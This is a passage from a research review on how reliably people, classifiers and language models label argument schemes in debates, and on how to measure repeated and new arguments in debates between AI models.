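Kappa can be unstable in a sample this small, as one part of the Periodic Table task shows. The labellers agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether an argument was first-order or second-order, but kappa was only 0.658 because almost every argument was first-order and chance alone would produce 94 per cent agreement. These figures fit a sample of 50 in which both labellers called 48 arguments first-order and one second-order, and disagreed about one. If the labeller who found only one second-order argument had found none, agreement would have dropped only to 96 per cent, but kappa would have dropped to 0. The other two decisions were more reliable, with a kappa of 0.851 for subject or predicate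 and 0.778 for fact, value or policy.

### Weaker agreement in other studies

Visser and colleagues' labellers had experience with schemes and worked on arguments that someone else had already found. In *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation* (Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez, 2019), two master's students of linguistics without that experience had to both find and label the arguments in 30 Swedish newspaper editorials. The students practised on three editorials, discussed the difficulties with the project leader, and then worked from Walton's descriptions of 30 common schemes.

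One student found 345 arguments and the other 195. They marked the same conclusion 71 times but gave it the same scheme only 9 times, or 17 times once Lindahl and colleagues had merged the schemes into broader groups. Part of this gap arose because the students often attached different premises to the same conclusion. Even in the 20 cases where they agreed on the conclusion and at least one premise, they chose the same scheme only twice. One student used "argument from evidence to a hypothesis" 105 times and the other used it 6 times. That scheme is the alternative to argument from sign at the last step of the Calder example.

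Annotators can still disagree about schemes when the arguments are marked in advance. *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2016) used essays in which earlier annotators had linked premises to claims. Nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation labelled the links, with three students assigned to each essay. They chose from a third taxonomy, which had eight schemes and a "no argument" option. All three students chose the same label for only 30 of 302 links. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.1.

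Musi and colleagues then improved the guidelines, trained two non-experts for two hours and had them relabel the ten essays with the worst agreement, alongside an expert. Kappa between the two non-experts was 0.307, compared with −0.01 for the same essays in the first round. Training probably helped, but the guidelines had also changed, and essays chosen for low agreement would tend to show higher agreement on a second attempt anyway.

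*A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora* (Lawrence, Visser and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project by Hansen and Walton, who sorted 256 arguments from newspaper coverage of an Ontario election into 14 schemes and a "none of the above" category. Four of the six labellers were not experts and found the work difficult. The other two, specialists in argumentation theory, also struggled with some of the arguments.

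A short list of labels doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023), which presents a system for generating arguments, one evaluator labelled 30 arguments using six labels and matched the dataset's reference labels in 16 cases (53.3 per cent). Saha and Srihari thought the evaluator was right and the reference label wrong in some of the others. The same evaluator then reviewed 200 labels assigned by a model and accepted 73 per cent of them. The two sets of arguments were different, but the gap suggests that people accept a plausible label more readily than they would choose it themselves. An audit in which people only confirm suggested labels could therefore make labelling look more reliable than it is.

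These studies used different texts, labels and measures, so their scores can't be compared directly. None of them varied training, guidelines and marking one at a time, so it's hard to say why Visser and colleagues' labellers succeeded. An auditor who starts from a raw transcript also has to find the arguments first, and people disagree about that too. Visser and colleagues took their transcript from a wider collection of 2016 election debates and online comments, where agreement on that earlier stage had a kappa of 0.610.

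### Why unstated premises cause disagreement

Speakers rarely state every premise, so a labeller often has to supply one before choosing a scheme. Musi and colleagues give the example of someone who says "We ran out of chocolate" to explain why they can't make brownies. The listener fills in that brownies need chocolate and that nobody can make something without its essential ingredients. The argument is easy to follow, but the scheme depends on the second, more abstract premise, which takes practice to put into words.

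Visser and colleagues' labellers disagreed for this reason about a remark Clinton made on taxes. She proposed to pay for her plans by raising taxes on the wealthy, and said it was time they paid their fair share to support the country. One labeller called this practical reasoning and the other called it an argument from values. The first label fits if the missing premise is that the country has a goal that requires the money, and the second fits if the missing premise is that her audience values fairness. Walton's compendium includes a variant that combines the two, value-based practical reasoning, but the labelling guidelines covered only the main schemes.

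The Argument Scheme Key would prevent this disagreement, because once a labeller decides that the conclusion is about an action, no later choice leads to argument from values. Yet Walton's conditions for identifying an argument from values allow it to support a policy. Under the key, an argument for an action that promotes a goal also counts as an argument from consequences, and practical reasoning is left for actions with no explicit goal, which is close to the reverse of the usual definition. Two people could follow the key and agree every time, yet mean something different by "practical reasoning" from what Walton meant, so high agreement doesn't show that the key's rules are good.

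Hansen and Walton's labellers had a similar problem with accusations of inconsistency. In an argument from inconsistency, the speaker points out that someone's position conflicts with an earlier commitment. The argument becomes a circumstantial ad hominem if the speaker also concludes that the person has a flawed character. A word like "hypocrite" makes that conclusion plain, but the speaker can leave the audience to draw it. Lawrence and colleagues recommend using the broader label, inconsistency, whenever the personal attack is in doubt.

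Labellers using the Periodic Table also disagree. Trump said that the man who set up Clinton's "illegal server" was taking the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to testify against oneself. One labeller read this as a statement of fact about the man's refusal, and the other read it as a value judgement about the server.

Labellers can also assign a scheme where there is no argument. In one essay from Musi and colleagues' collection, annotators had marked a sentence saying there should be no restrictions on artists' work as support for the claim that artists must have freedom, which it only restates. Musi and colleagues found that their first group of labellers tended to look for a scheme even in links like this, with no real inference. In the Clinton–Trump transcript, earlier annotators had marked 140 rephrasings separately from the 505 inferences. An audit that doesn't separate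 them could count restatements as further instances of a scheme.

### What counts as a new kind of argument

Leaving objections aside, the Calder debate contains three of Walton's schemes (expert opinion, sign and popular opinion) but only two types from Wagemans's Periodic Table. The argument from the nails is 1 pre FF. The arguments from Lund and Okafor's testimony and from the townspeople's belief are both 2 pre FF, because in each case the premise is a fact about who accepts the conclusion. The early side's appeal to local belief therefore adds a new kind of argument to the debate under Walton's taxonomy but not under Wagemans's.

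Walton's taxonomy and the Periodic Table each separate some arguments that the other groups together. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues cross-tabulate the Clinton–Trump labels in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*. Of the 81 arguments from example, the labellers could not classify seven by Periodic Table type, and the rest fall into 14 types. The most common Periodic Table type, a first-order predicate argument from one value judgement to another, contains at least 15 Walton schemes. A debater who gives one example to support a fact and another to support a value judgement has therefore used one Walton scheme but two Periodic Table types. Anyone claiming that a reply brought in a new kind of argument has to say which taxonomy they used, and the claim is more convincing if it holds under both.

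Labelling mistakes also tend to make debates appear to contain new schemes. Suppose every argument has one correct label, and labellers disagreed on about a quarter of the Walton labels because each independently got about one in seven wrong. If a debate contains eight arguments that all follow the same scheme, the chance that a labeller gives at least one of them a different label is about 70 per cent. The audit would then report a new scheme that the debaters never used. Schemes that appear only once need particular care, since a single mistake can produce one.

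Visser and colleagues assigned schemes to the 505 inferences but not to the 79 conflicts in the same transcript, where one statement contradicts or undercuts another. Musi and colleagues also left out attacks. So neither study's agreement figures cover objections, such as the one that Okafor copied his date from Lund's book, or the decision to file that objection under the backup evidence question.

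## How well software and language models label arguments by scheme

Labelling by hand is slow as well as inconsistent. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), five people searched tweets for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, at an estimated 7.5 tweets an hour. They reported that their work got noticeably worse after two hours of labelling in a day. An auditor with hundreds of debates needs software to do most of the labelling.

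Researchers have been building software to label arguments by scheme since at least 2011, when Feng and Hirst published *Classifying arguments by scheme*. They worked with the five most common schemes in Araucaria, a collection of arguments from the media and public institutions. Their program used key phrases and structural cues to decide whether an argument followed one particular scheme or one of the other four. It was right 63 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An audit requires choosing a single label from a longer list, which is harder.

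Most later studies report F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a debate contains 16 arguments from expert opinion, and the software gives that label to 10 arguments, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/16.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

Researchers usually average F1 across schemes, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one.

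### Seven schemes from online debates

The EthiX dataset contains 686 arguments about ethical questions, such as whether cloning humans is ethical, from the debating website Kialo. People labelled each argument by Walton scheme. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tested seven language models on the dataset, from the small Llama-3.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model received an argument and the question under debate, and labelled the argument with one of seven schemes: consequences, example, values, cause to effect, expert opinion, alternatives or analogy. A model that always answered "consequences", the most common scheme, would be right 25 per cent of the time.

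Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also varied the prompt by adding Walton's formal definitions, plainer descriptions written by ChatGPT, or a request to reason step by step. They tried each version with and without two labelled examples per scheme. These are the average F1 scores for two of the models.

| Added to the prompt | Claude 3.5, no examples | Claude 3.5, examples | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, examples |
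|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Formal definitions | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Plain descriptions | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Examples improved the score in every row, though definitions didn't help these two models. The top score, 0.65, was the best of any model and was only slightly above the 0.63 that ERNIE, an older and much smaller language model, reached after training on EthiX. Llama-3.2 never scored above 0.26. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also wrote the steps of the Argument Scheme Key into the prompt, but this didn't meaningfully improve the results.

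They suggest that formal definitions use technical language unlike most of the models' training text. Examples may also help because they show how the labellers applied the schemes. One of the examples for expert opinion is a survey that counted American prisoners with symptoms of mental disorder. No expert asserts anything in it, so a model working from Walton's definition would probably choose another label. An auditor who uses those examples also adopts the EthiX labellers' broad idea of expert opinion, which matters if the debaters cite many statistics.

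The models most often mislabelled arguments from cause to effect, usually as consequences or example, and next most often mislabelled arguments from expert opinion. One EthiX argument cites the World Health Organization as saying that masks reduce Covid transmission. It relies on an expert source, but it also contains an argument from consequences, because reducing transmission is a reason to wear masks. A single label can record only one of these schemes. *R-Debater* (2025), a system that generates debate speeches, includes a labelling agent that can give an utterance several schemes. That suits the mask argument, but an auditor who allowed multiple labels would count more schemes in the same transcript.

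About half of the EthiX arguments leave something unsaid, and Claude 3.5 still reached 0.62 on those. The missing part was mostly the conclusion, which the model could work out from the debate question. A missing premise is harder to recover. In their guidelines, Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of a tweet in which someone refuses the Covid vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The unstated premise is that vaccines cause infertility. Pastor and Oostdijk label this an argument from sign, but the argument's conclusion is about an action, so anyone following the Argument Scheme Key would arrive at a different scheme.

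Pastor and Oostdijk had their annotators write out the missing premise and state the pattern of reasoning as an "if … then" sentence, without requiring them to name a scheme. The resource covers 1,482 tweets, of which 502 contain an argument with a missing premise. Agreement on whether a tweet contains one was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The resource can't serve directly as a test of scheme labelling, but its first experiments are useful for training a labeller. Models trained on the full spread of annotators' answers detected these arguments better than models trained only on the majority answer, with the largest gains on tweets the annotators disagreed on.

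### Textbook arguments are much easier

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues ran the same prompts on arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written on request, one scheme at a time. The larger models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on these arguments when choosing among four schemes. The best score on EthiX arguments from the same four schemes was 0.72.

The generated arguments set out each premise in turn and often include words from the scheme's definition. One begins with the claim that a named doctor "is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research". Software can label that argument correctly by detecting the word "expert".

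In *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*, Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025) tested whether a classifier trained on such textbook arguments could label real speech. The real speech came from five episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer questions from an audience. They used four episodes for extra training and the fifth for testing. They trained the classifier, RoBERTa, a relative of Google's language model BERT, on one of two versions of the textbook collection. The first had 1,893 complete arguments. For the second, they broke the arguments into every possible combination of their premises and conclusion, which gave 23,471 fragments closer to ordinary speech.

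| Model and training | F1, more than 20 schemes | F1, eight families |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, complete textbook arguments | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa, textbook fragments | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa, complete arguments, then real dialogue | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa, fragments, then real dialogue | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), best prompt | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Training only on textbook arguments barely helped with naming individual schemes. Grouping the schemes into eight families helped far more, and so did a few hundred real arguments. Llama was the best at individual schemes, but Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues still judged it too weak for automatic labelling. It scored 0.29 with textbook examples in the prompt, 0.22 with examples from real dialogue, and 0.19 with descriptions of the schemes but no examples.

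Grouping schemes into families preserves some of the distinctions an auditor needs. In the Calder debate, the arguments based on the experts' testimony, the machine-cut nails and the townspeople's belief would fall into three different families. But if a debater switched from an argument from sign to an argument from best explanation, the family label would stay the same.

These scores are also based on weak data. Two of the researchers labelled the dialogue, and their kappa was 0.39 on the 12 per cent used to check agreement. When experts disagree that much, even a very good classifier will often differ from the reference label. Some families also had very few arguments. The family that contains analogy, example and precedent had only four in the test episode, so changing one or two labels could noticeably shift the average.

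Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues examined 891 arguments and found that only 441 fitted one of their 24 schemes. They tested the models only on arguments that fitted, which made the test easier in one respect than labelling a real transcript. Software that must choose a scheme for every argument in a transcript would also label those that fit none.

Llama was also asked to explain its choices. Some explanations of correct labels looked reasonable but either quoted the wrong part of the argument or described the scheme in general terms without citing anything the speaker had said. An auditor shouldn't take a fluent explanation as evidence that the label is right.

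### The same schemes in an election debate

Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, compared EthiX with the 2016 Clinton–Trump debate that Visser and colleagues had labelled. Using four schemes that occur in both, they tested GPT-4o-mini with examples in its prompt and BERT trained on labelled arguments. In the simpler set-up, each model chose among the four schemes in one step.

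| F1 by scheme | EthiX, GPT-4o-mini | EthiX, BERT | Election, GPT-4o-mini | Election, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Values | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Cause to effect | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Consequences | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both models did much worse on the election debate. GPT-4o-mini recognised only one of ten arguments from example, the most common scheme in that debate, so a count based on its labels would badly misrepresent how the candidates argued. BERT missed every argument from values, probably because the debate has only 15 of them, which left few for training.

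Heinrich and colleagues attribute the gap to missing context. In one of the election arguments, Trump says he is proud to have the National Rifle Association's endorsement and calls its members very good people. The reference label is cause to effect, which is hard to guess without the rest of the exchange. Visser and colleagues' labellers agreed fairly well on this debate, so people can label its arguments with some consistency.

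In the second set-up, the software worked through a shortened version of the Argument Scheme Key with three questions: whether the conclusion is about an action, whether the argument mentions values, and whether it relies on a cause. This lowered the averages to 0.44 and 0.68 on EthiX, and to 0.33 and 0.38 on the election debate. A wrong answer at any step usually leads to a wrong scheme. The nails argument needs ten correct choices in the full key, and software that got each choice right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time.

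The step-by-step version shows where the software goes wrong. On EthiX, GPT-4o-mini classified only three of ten arguments from consequences as about an action, so an auditor would know to rewrite the question about actions. Both programs also had trouble distinguishing between arguments from example and arguments from cause to effect at the last step.

All these figures come from ten arguments per scheme. BERT's best result was 29 right out of 40, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 84 per cent. BERT and GPT-4o-mini differed by three arguments out of 40 on EthiX, which could easily be chance.

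### Tests from 2026

Current language models would probably do better than the older ones in the 2025 studies. The newest public test of scheme labelling is part of Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition for argument-analysis software. It uses Reddit comments and replaces named schemes with two broad questions. One is whether the argument is practical (it assesses a course of action) or epistemic (it supports a judgement about how things are). The other is whether the argument is internal (based on the subject matter itself) or external (based on a source such as an expert or popular opinion).

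Even with such coarse labels, the best average F1 in the Touché (2026) results was 0.72 among software that did not use the specially rewritten text. The winning entry scored 0.95 on epistemic arguments, 0.77 on practical ones and 0.96 on internal ones, but only 0.18 on external ones. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 118 arguments, only five of them external. The winner found one of the five and wrongly labelled five other arguments external. The runner-up found three but wrongly labelled about 33 others. Five cases are too few to show exactly how well software recognises external arguments, but false alarms on that scale would far outnumber the real ones in an audit.

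Competitors could also use a version of each comment that the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels. The best score on that text was 0.98. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.88, which suggests that the rewritten wording gave away the labels. An auditor will never have such a text, because writing it requires already knowing the label.

Two other studies from 2026 tested recent models on broader labels than Walton's schemes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the types of argument in legal submissions. It matched the human label for the first argument in 70 per cent of submissions, for the last in 60 per cent and for the main one in 50 per cent. The two human annotators counted the same number of arguments in only one of 50 submissions, because one divided the text more finely. An auditor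 therefore has to define what counts as one argument before comparing the software's labels with a person's.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to label types of proposition in persuasive exchanges. The model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators at least as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other (kappa of 0.454 and 0.683, compared with 0.450). They matched the labels of another model, GLM-5.2, even more closely, at 0.751. Checking one model's labels against another's is therefore risky, because two models can share a way of interpreting an argument that people don't share.

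### Why a sound argument can look like a fallacy

An auditor might also want software to assess whether an argument is good. Fallacy detectors seem to do this, because many fallacies are familiar schemes that fail a critical question. For example, citing a climatologist on the climate is a sound argument from expert opinion, but citing a talk-show host fails the critical question about expertise, and fallacy researchers call it an appeal to authority.

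*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) examines the data that researchers use to train and test fallacy detectors. Each benchmark has several types of fallacy and a "none" category for everything else. Two annotators searched 183 "none" items from four benchmarks for sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies, and found three. The rest were bare opinions, off-topic remarks, fragments, and arguments built on other schemes.

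In such data, nearly every text that cites an authority has the label "appeal to authority", and almost no text labeled "none" cites one. A detector trained on this data can score well by treating any mention of an authority as a fallacy, without checking whether the authority is qualified. Testing on the benchmark won't reveal this mistake, because the benchmark contains almost no sound appeals to experts for the detector to mislabel.

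Singh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write two sound arguments for each fallacious one, on the same topic and of similar length. One used the fallacy's scheme correctly and the other used a different scheme. They ran a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles. It flagged as fallacies 16.6 per cent of the benchmark items labelled "none" (no fallacy), but 58.9 per cent of the sound arguments that shared a fallacy's scheme. Three people who didn't know the classifier's answers checked 72 of the matched arguments from two benchmarks and judged 67 of them valid.

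When arguments used a different scheme, the classifier gave 85.9 per cent of them the fallacy name for that scheme and 0.4 per cent the name of the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise schemes but was poor at judging whether an argument used its scheme properly. Generated text can't fully explain this, because the classifier also flagged seven of the 13 sound, scheme-matched arguments written by people that Singh and colleagues found. It flagged only 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes.

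Language models that had no training on the benchmark had the same problem, but less severely and less consistently. When the prompt asked for a type of fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1 per cent of the "none" items and 37.6 per cent of the scheme-matched sound arguments. The rates were 53.9 and 66.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly equal for Qwen3.6-27B. When the prompt asked only whether the argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the sound arguments less often than the "none" items. Having to name a fallacy seems to push a model towards the nearest scheme. An auditor should therefore use separate prompts to ask which scheme an argument follows and whether it is sound.

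In the Calder debate, a detector of this kind might label Lund's testimony "appeal to authority." That is the correct scheme, but the label is worthless as a criticism because the detector has not checked what she knows about mills. The late side's objection about her field is the useful criticism.

### From human speech to debates between models

Accuracy on election debates is a poor guide to accuracy on debates between models, and may understate it. Candidates interrupt each other and refer back to things they said minutes earlier, while models usually write complete sentences and make their references clear. Models' arguments should therefore be easier for software to label.

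The near-perfect scores on generated arguments are just as misleading in the other direction, because the models that wrote those arguments were told to follow a scheme. A debater told to win may leave a weak premise unstated. Clear prose alone doesn't ensure accurate labeling. The best software averaged only 0.72 on the Touché comments without the label-based rewriting, even though these were versions of the Reddit originals with the missing context filled in.

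None of these tests measured how well models or other software label Walton's schemes in debates between models. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) had a model label arguments from such debates, but it used the paper's own nine broad types, such as causal, moral and economic. The model sometimes returned types that weren't on the list. The researchers used the labels only for side analyses and measured repetition separately, by comparing the meaning of the arguments.

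For now, the most reliable label is whether an argument is about what to do or what is true. It is also the least useful in a debate over a factual question, because nearly every argument gets the same label. The next best is a short list of common schemes, or a set of families, with examples from debates like those being audited. EthiX suggests that older models would get roughly two in three of these labels right. Individual labels from a list of 20 or more schemes are only suggestions for a person to check.

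Arguments from a source need particular care, because software often mislabels them and AI debates are full of them. In the hidden-text setting, debaters quote the story constantly, and a labeller could easily mistake a quotation offered as a sign of what a character did for an argument from authority. A bigger gap is that no score here measures whether software can identify which critical question an objection raises, so a person would still have to label objections such as the reply that Okafor copied his date from Lund.

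## What debate transcripts show about new and repeated arguments

Researchers cannot yet reliably label the schemes in debates between models. Repeated content is easier to measure because software can compare the meaning of two arguments without identifying the scheme of either. Most evidence on repetition in model-written arguments is therefore about content rather than schemes.

### Measuring similarity to earlier arguments

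*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* examines repetition in 426 debates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, once in each of six languages. Two models argued each side, and each model spoke twice, for a total of eight turns of four or five sentences: two openings, two rebuttals, two cross-examination turns and two closings.

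Another model, Llama 4 Scout, split each turn into as many as four arguments. An embedding model then converted the claim of each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, and a score of 1 means that the embedding model finds no difference between the claims. The study calls its measure prior-argument similarity:

argument's score = highest cosine similarity between its claim and any claim from an earlier turn

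turn's score = average of the scores of the arguments in that turn

If a closing speech makes three arguments whose closest earlier matches score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the speech scores their average, 0.7. The average turn in the English debates scored 0.66. In one debate, GPT-5.5 claimed that people can assess the quality of art objectively, and two turns later DeepSeek claimed that they can evaluate it objectively. That pair scored 0.997.

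Scores rise as a debate goes on, but this may be because later speeches are compared with more earlier arguments, rather than because the debaters are running out of things to say. At about four arguments a turn, the second speech is compared with four earlier arguments and the last with about 27. If each earlier argument had a 5 per cent chance of being a close match by coincidence, the chance of at least one close match would be 19 per cent for the second speech and 75 per cent for the last. A fair comparison would match every turn against the same number of earlier arguments. The study made this correction when it compared languages, but its turn-by-turn results compare each turn with all earlier arguments.

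The main version of the score also compares only claims, not the evidence for them, so it can be high even when an argument adds new premises. In the Calder debate, Lund and Okafor both support the claim that the mill dates from the 1780s. If the software recorded that claim for each of them, Okafor's testimony would look like almost pure repetition, although he is a new witness.

The score depends heavily on the embedding model. Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian debates scored lower than English ones with one model and higher with two others. Chinese debates scored higher than English ones with all three. With the main model, the gap between Chinese and English was 0.047, but it fell to 0.009 when the Chinese debates were translated into English before scoring. An auditor therefore can't take a cut-off such as 0.7 from one study and treat everything above it as repetition.

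### What readers count as repetition

Two annotators read 200 pairs of arguments, each with a later argument and an earlier one from the same debate. They labelled the later argument as new, topically related, a partial repetition or extension, or a substantive repetition. They agreed well on whether an argument was a repetition of either kind (a kappa of 0.733), but the similarity score matched their labels poorly. The rank correlation between the score and the labels was 0.195, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. When a pair labelled as repetition was compared with one that was not, the repetition had the higher score only 59 per cent of the time.

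DeepSeek's labels for the same pairs ordered them much better, with a correlation of 0.553. However, DeepSeek labelled 167 of the 200 later arguments as new, while the annotators labelled none of them as new. A model that ranks pairs well by repetition can still badly underestimate how much repetition there is.

The annotators' labels, weighted to represent the debates as a whole, give a better estimate. About 56 per cent of the English arguments repeated an earlier one at least in part, and 21 per cent were substantive repetitions. With so few pairs, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent. The Chinese figures were similar, at 55 and 17 per cent. The "partial repetition or extension" label also covers arguments that add a premise, so the figure for substantive repetitions is a closer measure of restatement.

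Even the stricter label can be disputed. In a debate on subscription services, one speaker argued that they weaken consumers' property rights and choice. A later speaker argued that they replace ownership with endless renting, so people lose control of content they have paid for. Both annotators called this a substantive repetition. An auditor looking for new premises might disagree, because the later speaker explains how the loss happens.

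The study also took 200 pairs from the most similar tenth and had DeepSeek decide what the later argument was doing.

| Later argument | English | Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the earlier one | 40.0% | 17.0% | 28.5% |
| Rebuts or responds to it | 28.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Refines or extends it | 32.0% | 41.0% | 36.5% |

Rebuttals score highly on similarity because a speaker who denies a claim usually has to mention it. One English speaker, for example, mentioned an opponent's point about flexibility to challenge it, and the pair scored 0.705. Deleting the most similar arguments from a transcript would therefore remove many replies that a judge needs. The restatement share may be too low, since DeepSeek had recognised repetition much less often than people did, and a person checked only 20 of these labels.

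### A second round with little new content

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured novelty as distance from what the speakers had already said. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, decided whether some evidence supported a claim. They wrote independently in the first round. In the second, they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts, which a fixed rule then combined.

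Ji used an embedding model to compare about 61,000 second-round arguments with everything in the first round, where a score of 0 means that the model detected nothing new. The median was 0.068, the mean was 0.108, and 95 per cent of the arguments scored below about 0.35. Second-round arguments were closer to what the other two agents had written (a median of 0.088) than to the agent's own first argument (0.145). The agents may have borrowed from one another, but the distance would be shorter anyway because two agents provide more text to match than one.

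The panel had little chance to offer new facts because all three agents started with the same evidence. In the hidden-text setting, debaters can keep quoting passages the judge hasn't seen, so their later turns could contain far more new premises. Unlike debaters in an oversight experiment, Ji's agents also weren't assigned opposing answers and had no weaker judge to convince.

Ji concludes that the second round mostly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim. On one dataset, the panel recognised 76 per cent of supported claims, compared with 58 per cent for a single model, and the two were about equally good at rejecting unsupported ones. On another, the panel rejected more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. These comparisons are weak evidence about debate, because the single model was GPT-5 mini and the panel used GPT-5.5 Chat.

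A comparison within the panel avoids that problem. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.6 per cent when the agents could see the earlier round and 78.8 per cent when they could not. The agents already had all the evidence in the earlier arguments, yet reading those arguments seems to have helped. An argument can draw attention to a detail its reader has overlooked, and an average novelty score doesn't measure that effect.

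### What embedding distance can miss

Two arguments can be close in meaning but differ on the one point that matters. An embedding model would probably place Bob's objections to Alice's figures of 72, 37 and 28 very close together, although each objection brings the judge nearer to the faulty receipt. "Okafor examined the mill" and "Okafor never examined the mill" share nearly all their words, but the second removes the judge's reason to trust him. A short new fact may also barely change the score of a long speech that otherwise repeats earlier points.

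The median describes the typical argument, but a judge may need only one good objection. About 3,000 of the 61,000 arguments (5 per cent) have a distance above 0.347, and Ji accepts that some second-round arguments may have been useful.

A large distance doesn't show that an argument is useful either, since a speaker can wander off the subject or invent a fact. In a sample of 3,000 of the panel's arguments, those that scored higher for new information were somewhat less likely to have a correct verdict (a correlation of −0.21). Ji suggests that new material appears more often in difficult cases. If so, the new material may not have caused the mistakes, but an auditor still shouldn't use novelty as a measure of quality.

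### Telling debaters to say something new

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* tested whether a simple instruction reduces repetition. The models debated every motion again in all six languages, with an instruction to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on a group or trade-off that had not yet appeared. Similarity fell slightly in every language and with every embedding model. In English, it fell by about 0.02 from 0.66. A stricter instruction, to review the whole debate silently and restate none of it, lowered English similarity by 0.029 in a smaller test with ten motions.

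Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not taken part in the debates, rated them on ten-point scales. The first instruction raised the English debates' ratings by 0.90 points for argument development and 0.76 for the quality of the final arguments. The Chinese debates gained 0.96 for development, but their 0.27 gain for final quality was too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction also made the English transcripts about 24 per cent longer, so some of the higher ratings may reflect length. Equal drops in similarity did not bring equal gains in quality, so the similarity score is a poor target for training debaters.

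A debater could follow the instruction by adding one more example to an argument from example. This would add new premises but keep the same scheme, so the fall in similarity doesn't show whether the models began to argue in different ways.

### Different models often choose the same arguments

Repetition can begin before debaters read each other's work. *Argument Collapse* (Kim et al., 2026) compared essays that people and five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) wrote separately on the same questions. Because the models weren't replying to anyone, the results concern the arguments a model is likely to start with and can't show whether an opponent would draw out others.

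The human essays came from 195 *New York Times* debates and 61 *Boston Review* forums. Kim and colleagues used Gemini to extract each essay's main argument and to judge whether two main arguments substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the unique rate for samples of equal size:

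unique rate = average, over all arguments in the group, of C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

Here N is the size of the group, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with a given argument, and m is the sample size. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the given argument has no match in a random sample that includes it.

Suppose six people write essays. Three make the same main argument, and the other three each make a different one. In a random sample of three essays, each essay appears with two of the other five. There are ten possible pairs, and three of them contain no other essay with the shared argument, so an essay that makes that argument has a 0.3 chance of looking unique. The other three essays always look unique. The unique rate is therefore (3 × 0.3 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.65 on average. In a sample of all six, it is 0.5,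 even though the essays are the same.

| Arguments from the *New York Times* debates | People | Models, plain prompt | Models, asked for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82%, depending on the model |
| Supporting arguments that are unique, when the main argument is the same | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |

In the longer *Boston Review* essays, 78.6 per cent of humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4 per cent of those from models given the plain prompt.

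Part of the gap comes from how the essays were chosen. When newspaper editors invite several people to debate a question, they probably look for people who will disagree. For the plain prompt, Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several essays to one representative main argument, which would tend to leave out its rarer ideas. Even so, it is striking how rarely models from five companies differed.

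When a model had to write a varied set of essays, it recovered between 50 per cent (Claude) and 55 per cent (Gemini) of the distinct human arguments. All five models together recovered 73.9 per cent. They found 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8 per cent of those that only one person had made.

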